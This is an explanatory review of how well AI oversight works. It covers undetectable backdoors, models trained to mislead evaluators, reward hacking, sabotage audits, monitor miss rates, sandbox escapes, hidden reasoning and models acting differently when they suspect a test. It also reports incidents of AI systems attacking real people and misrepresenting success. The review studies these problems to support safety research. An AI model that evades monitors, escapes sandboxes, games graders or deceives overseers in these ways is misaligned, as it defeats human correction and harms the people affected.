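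Better tests for primes exist, so this is not a real case of indistinguishable mechanisms, and the post's author knew of none. He still saw only about a 20% chance that distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable in a sense strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. If no efficient program can tell tampering from success, rewarding honest answers can't help, because there is no honest reporter for training to find. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, would face the same obstacle. The author considers several ways around this, such as making sensors so robust that tampering is harder than doing the task, but he is wary of that one because a mistaken assumption or an outside shock could still let tampering succeed.

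Experiments have made progress on easier versions of the problem. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of information, such as that the user is female, but deny having it. Many of their techniques helped an auditor guess the secret more often than simple baselines did. The researchers could check the guesses because they had planted the secrets, whereas in the hard case nobody can check.

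Attempts to detect unusual internal mechanisms have had mixed results. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found detectors that worked well on some tasks but none that worked across all the models and tasks they tested. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) instead checks whether trusted examples can account for a model's behaviour on a new input. It reports that this method consistently performed well at detecting several kinds of planted behaviour in language models, even when the attacker had disguised the model's internal activity.

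*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes another approach, which is to tell the model during training how capable its evaluator is, in the hope that the model will generalise to an ideal evaluator who sees everything. No such evaluator is available to check whether it does. In 2026 the alignment blog of the AI company Anthropic still listed eliciting latent knowledge among the tasks that are hard to supervise.

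The problem is still open. Christiano, who helped pose it, returned to lead the Alignment Research Center in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes a plan to explain mechanistically why a network behaves as it does and to use the explanation to predict when its behaviour will change. He gives the center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes the researchers' work obsolete.

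### Whether the hidden part does harm

A gap in what overseers can see may not matter. In a plant with a stable zero, the hidden deviation fades, and much of what overseers miss in an AI's work is presumably trivial. But while an engineer can calculate whether a plant's hidden deviation will grow, no comparable calculation exists for an AI system.

The closest parallel is a result by Lang and colleagues on what feedback leaves undetermined. In some settings, a scoring that fits all the feedback can lead to arbitrarily bad results. In others, including the example with the long report, the feedback determines everything important, and a training program given the overseer's beliefs can recover the right values. They tried such a program in four small test settings. It found the best policy in three, once by luck, while standard training found it in none.

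Harm also tends to become visible eventually. An overflowing tank leaves a wet floor, and the owner of the vault will notice the fake diamond when trying to sell it. But by then the overseer has already approved the plan, just as the detector in the four-tank experiment raised its alarm only after the tank was empty.

There is some direct evidence that unapproved behaviour by AI systems can be serious. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) mentions cases in which Anthropic's AI model Claude and other AI systems carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Because all these cases were discovered, we can't tell from them how much goes unnoticed.

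### Backdoors hidden from every efficient test

Control theorists usually place no limit on the monitor's computing power. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove a limit that depends on computing power, where evidence of tampering may be present but no efficient program can recognise it. A *backdoor* is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change a model's output by slightly altering its input. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a program that approves loans. If the company plants a backdoor, it could sell applicants small changes to their forms that guarantee approval.

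Let $h$ be an honestly trained classifier and $\tilde h$ one with a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if every test $T$ that runs in polynomial time satisfies

$$\big|\Pr[T(\tilde h) = 1] - \Pr[T(h) = 1]\big| \le \operatorname{negl}(n).$$

Here $n$ sets the difficulty of the underlying cryptographic problem, and the right side shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in $n$. If we treat an output of 1 as an alarm, the left side is the gap between the detection and false-alarm probabilities, as in the stricter form of ε-stealth. But the inequality only has to hold for efficient tests.

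Goldwasser and colleagues prove this in two settings. In the first, the tester can submit inputs and see the outputs but can't look inside the model. Any classifier can then be given an undetectable backdoor, and nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. In the second, the tester receives the full description of the model and its training data. This result is stronger but covers only two simple types of model. Both results assume that certain cryptographic or mathematical problems are hard, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

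A zero-dynamics attack leaves no evidence in the measurements, and an ε-stealthy attack leaves little at each time step. An undetectable backdoor may leave plenty of evidence in the model, but finding it would take an impractical amount of computation.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find such a backdoor. If one input in a billion triggers it, a million random tests have a 0.1% chance of including a trigger. The theorem shows that the second premise can hold even for an overseer who has all of a model's weights. But it assumes a malicious trainer who plants the backdoor, so it gives no reason to expect ordinary training to produce one.

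Later work limits where the theorem applies. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can plant a trigger only through the labels of the training examples. For the attack to work, training must learn from those labels which inputs count as triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule, so learning it can't be harder for the defender than for the original training. However, the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which may be difficult to obtain.

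*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies attackers whose backdoor must work for a randomly chosen trigger. When computing power is limited, defence is easier than learning, but it is impossible for models complex enough that their workings can be disguised. However, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes provably weaken or remove a backdoor without finding it, if the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure. Similarly, a power grid run with spare capacity can withstand false data that nobody has noticed.

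### Where the comparison fails

No theorem about zero dynamics applies to an AI system. The proofs for linear plants depend on subtracting one possible history of the plant from another, and subtracting one language model answer from another gives nothing comparable. An AI system has no invariant zeros to calculate, and no number of sensors guarantees that an overseer would notice an error. The nonlinear theorems don't apply either, because they require equations of motion and proofs about how different runs converge or separate, which nobody has for a large language model or a human judge.

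Perrier gives a toy linear model of AI training in which the weights form a list $w$ and a safety score is $y = c^{T}w$ plus noise. Any change of the weights at right angles to $c$ leaves the score unchanged, so with $n$ weights there are $n - 1$ independent hidden directions. We can infer little from this about a real system, because its overseer can ask millions of different questions, and each answer depends on the weights in a different, nonlinear way. Perrier acknowledges the objection that formal methods are infeasible for such systems and replies that control theory can still help estimate how uncertain one should be.

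Overseers also lack a description of the healthy system, which a plant's operator has. An anomaly detector is built on a description of how the plant should behave, and the attacker is an outsider who interferes with it. In AI oversight, the system itself may be the source of the error, and the overseer's idea of a correct answer may be wrong. Christiano points out that nobody can predict, by analysing how a current model works, how often it will solve simple, randomly generated problems, so one can only run it and count.

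In other ways overseers are better off than operators. They can give an AI system the same text again with one detail changed, whereas an operator can't refill a tank to exactly the same state and repeat the last hour. If a system that ranks job applicants gives a different ranking when only a name changes, the overseer has evidence that the name affects the ranking, which no single ranking would reveal.

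An overseer can also compare answers from several copies of a model, much as an operator compares several gauges. But a majority vote helps only if most of the answers are right, and if the model learned a mistake in training, every copy may repeat it. Comparing models that were trained differently is more reliable, to the extent that their mistakes are independent.

In a linear plant, a test signal such as a watermark can't expose an undetectable attack. Changing the test can help more with an AI system, which is not linear, because an unusual question may bring out behaviour that ordinary questions never would.

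Overseers can also look inside the system. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe another's internal activations in words and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. A good reconstruction means the words carried much of the information. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions that are true or readable, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Anthropic also reports finding an internal "workspace" in Claude with content that does not appear in its output.

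These tools work like extra sensors, and they have errors of their own. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic toward methods that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

The tools have become more important because overseers may learn less from visible text than they used to. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. When it does so, an overseer who reads only the written reasoning loses a measurement.

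Unlike a tank, an AI system may take its overseer into account. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model's activations indicated that it believed it was being tested, though its output did not mention this. A system that recognises a test can behave differently during it, in which case repeating the test or running it on more copies would produce the same reassuring results.

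## How often people and models that check AI output are wrong

Researchers can test an overseer the way engineers test an anomaly detector, by giving it outputs they already know to be good or bad. The *miss rate* is the share of bad outputs that the overseer accepts, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of good outputs that it rejects. Papers on AI sometimes call an accepted wrong answer a "false positive", because the evaluator's positive verdict was false, but in anomaly detection the same error is called a miss.

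### People with a few minutes per answer

If training rewards whatever overseers approve, overseers should miss a larger share of wrong outputs. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) with two small language models, one answering questions about long passages and the other writing programs. People judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers checked the answers, with three minutes for each and access to the passage. Ten students who knew the programming language checked the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run the code on their own test inputs.

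The training used automatic scores in place of human approval. For the reading questions, the researchers tried one score learned from careful judgments of similar answers and another learned from user preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programs, they gave a high score to any that passed the two simplest available tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

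| Task and training score | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before → after | All judgments that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, careful judgments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. Each reading question had only two possible answers, so evaluators who were wrong 58.5% of the time did worse than chance. Evaluators put in at least as much effort as before. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote more tests.

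None of this is evidence that the models meant to deceive anyone. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on correctness instead of approval, its wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed score was the cause. They also tested a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on the models trained for approval, and it did little better than guessing. Similar probes had been almost perfect at recognising faulty code from a model with a deliberately planted backdoor. A detector that works on planted deception may therefore be useless against ordinary errors that happen to look convincing.

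These results are from 2024, and the models were far weaker than today's. The evaluators also had less time than a careful professional would take. Wen and colleagues suggested helping evaluators with AI critiques or debates between models, but noted that most studies of these methods had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors.

### People and AI auditors on the same task

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) describes a more recent and harder test, in which people and AI models looked for 33 sabotage mechanisms in complete records of research projects. Three to six people audited each record, and together they identified 17 of the 33 at least in part. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 each audited every record twice, and each also identified 17.

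With half credit for partial answers, people scored 47.0%, Fable 45.5% and Astra 42.4%. They made 14, 13 and 11 complete identifications, respectively. A single AI audit was probably better than a single human one at identifying the sabotage, even though the models couldn't run experiments to check their suspicions. AI auditors could therefore make such checks much cheaper, and more of them could work on each record. But the people and the two models each missed 16 of the 33 mechanisms completely, and the paper concludes that the auditors would not separate sabotaged from honest work well enough where sabotage is rarer.

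### What automated monitors catch

Monitors do better when they look for a known kind of misconduct. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports 505 confirmed hacks in 677 attempts by AI agents that were allowed to hack. A review panel that saw only the submitted work cleared 33 of them, a miss rate of 6.5%. The panel was least likely to miss the hacks with the highest scores. But the count includes only hacks that a panel had confirmed, so it leaves out any that nobody could recognise.

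*HACKTRACE* (2026) compares detectors of shortcuts in AI-written code, each set to flag 1% of honest work. The best caught 98% of the shortcuts, probes caught 91 to 93%, and a method that needs no training caught 68%. One detector that caught 92% overall caught only 71% on tasks where the model could edit the tests for its code.

Even the labels treated as correct in such a comparison are uncertain. A person who checked 305 of them disagreed with nine, five of them over whether a particular edit to a test file counted as a shortcut. A 3% disagreement rate matters when the detectors' false-alarm rate is supposed to be 1%. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, though, so the rate across all the labels is probably lower.

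Lindsey says that Anthropic already runs monitors in production built on tools that put a model's internal activity into words, but that these monitors are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

A monitor's measured miss rate also depends on how its test cases are made. Before a model's release there are no real cases of harm to test a monitor on, so developers fabricate some. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests new models, found that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers had produced the examples. UK AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) adds that nobody yet knows how to show that fabricated examples are representative of real ones. The same problem arose with the control detectors that caught every random attack but failed against an attacker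 who had studied them.

### The price of catching more

A monitor that flags 1 in 1,000 harmless outputs raises about 1,000 false alarms per million outputs. If each takes five minutes to check, one person would need about two working weeks to check them all. A service with 100 million outputs a day would need about a thousand full-time reviewers for the false alarms alone.

The operator can raise the monitor's threshold to reduce false alarms, but the monitor then misses more harmful outputs. Suppose the monitor gives every output a suspicion score. Scores for harmless outputs follow a bell curve, and scores for harmful outputs follow the same curve shifted four standard deviations higher. If 100 in a million outputs are harmful, raising the threshold changes the number of false alarms and misses as follows:

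| Harmless outputs flagged | False alarms per million | Harmful outputs caught, of 100 | Alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 95 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 82 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 61 | 38% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 40 | 80% |

The last column depends heavily on how common the harm is. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresented success in about 2%. In one, the agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one it couldn't convert. Severe cases of evading monitoring were about as common. If 2% of outputs were harmful, 94% of the alarms in the table's second row would be genuine. A monitor that is practical for common misconduct can therefore be nearly useless for rare disasters.

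In 2026, after its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be isolated, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A first filter picked out the 9.2 million (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe.

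Finding the four incidents again is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show how often incidents that look different are missed. Misses also don't always come from poor judgment. Anthropic's earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed the fourth incident because it left out some transcripts from tests with internet access.

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how the evaluation organisation METR investigated a break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. People have to rely on AI to read that much text, and METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the evidence. It still had doubts about whether those models were describing the agents' conduct correctly.

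AI auditors can also report problems that don't exist. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded auditors for alarming findings, or for correctly reporting a behaviour planted in the model under investigation. The auditors learned to invent alarming findings or to state conclusions they hadn't established. A different reward helped, but the researchers also had to include harmless models in the training to keep false positives low. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* summarises a study in which AI models caught about 98% of reward hacking but raised three false alarms for every two correct ones.

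Adjusting a monitor to produce fewer false positives also makes it miss more real misconduct. UK AISI repeatedly made this adjustment to a monitor that detects cheating, so it treats the number of cases the monitor found as a lower bound.

### When there is less to read

Many monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

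*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, describes UK AISI tests in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The best model UK AISI had previously tested managed problems of about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when told to, though they have difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. UK AISI tested such omissions only with explicit instructions, so the results don't show how often models omit things in ordinary use.

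In the weakest of UK AISI's simulated *sandboxes*, isolated environments that limit what a model can reach, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% differs from the monitor's miss rate because it is a share of all attempts, including those that failed whether or not the monitor noticed them. It also excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so about 16% of all runs ended in an unnoticed escape. The model was a pre-release version without its safeguards. The monitor could not read the model's reasoning, but it caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

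Other evidence suggests that models' reasoning is still worth reading. OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to alter their own records and weaken monitoring, but had been open about it in their reasoning. UK AISI compared models' reasoning with what they told users, in simulations where a model had already begun to sabotage a task. When Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning and its actions disagreed in 65% of cases, against 5 to 8% for two earlier Claude models. This is some evidence of concealment, unlike the results of the experiment by Wen and colleagues. But the testers had supplied the earlier sabotage, so the 65% doesn't measure how often a model would start or hide sabotage by itself.

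UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misconduct that is hard to disguise or requires long reasoning. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood.

### Models that suspect a test

Testing before release is another form of oversight, and it works only if a model behaves in use as it did in the test. Suppose a model completes 200 test runs without misbehaving. If it would behave the same way in use, its true rate of misbehaviour is probably below 1.5%, because a higher rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. But if the model classifies 96% of the runs as likely tests and always behaves well in those, only the other eight runs show how it would behave in use. By the same 5% threshold, eight clean runs are compatible with a misbehaviour rate of up to 31%.

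The 96% figure comes from 凤凰网科技, which reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation in that share of the runs in one of UK AISI's pre-release tests. The calculation is a worst case, since a model can consider the possibility without acting differently.

To check whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity and had another model judge whether this awareness had shaped a substantive choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that the judge found such an effect in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36% for three other recent Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic's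 *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

This uncertainty has already led to a disagreement. In July 2026, during a UK AISI security test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Newer models behaved better in later tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this is due to improved training or to the models' awareness of being tested, either of which would lead to good behaviour in a test.

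Models that suspect they are being tested don't always behave better. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 security incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the scenario in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies. They therefore recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.
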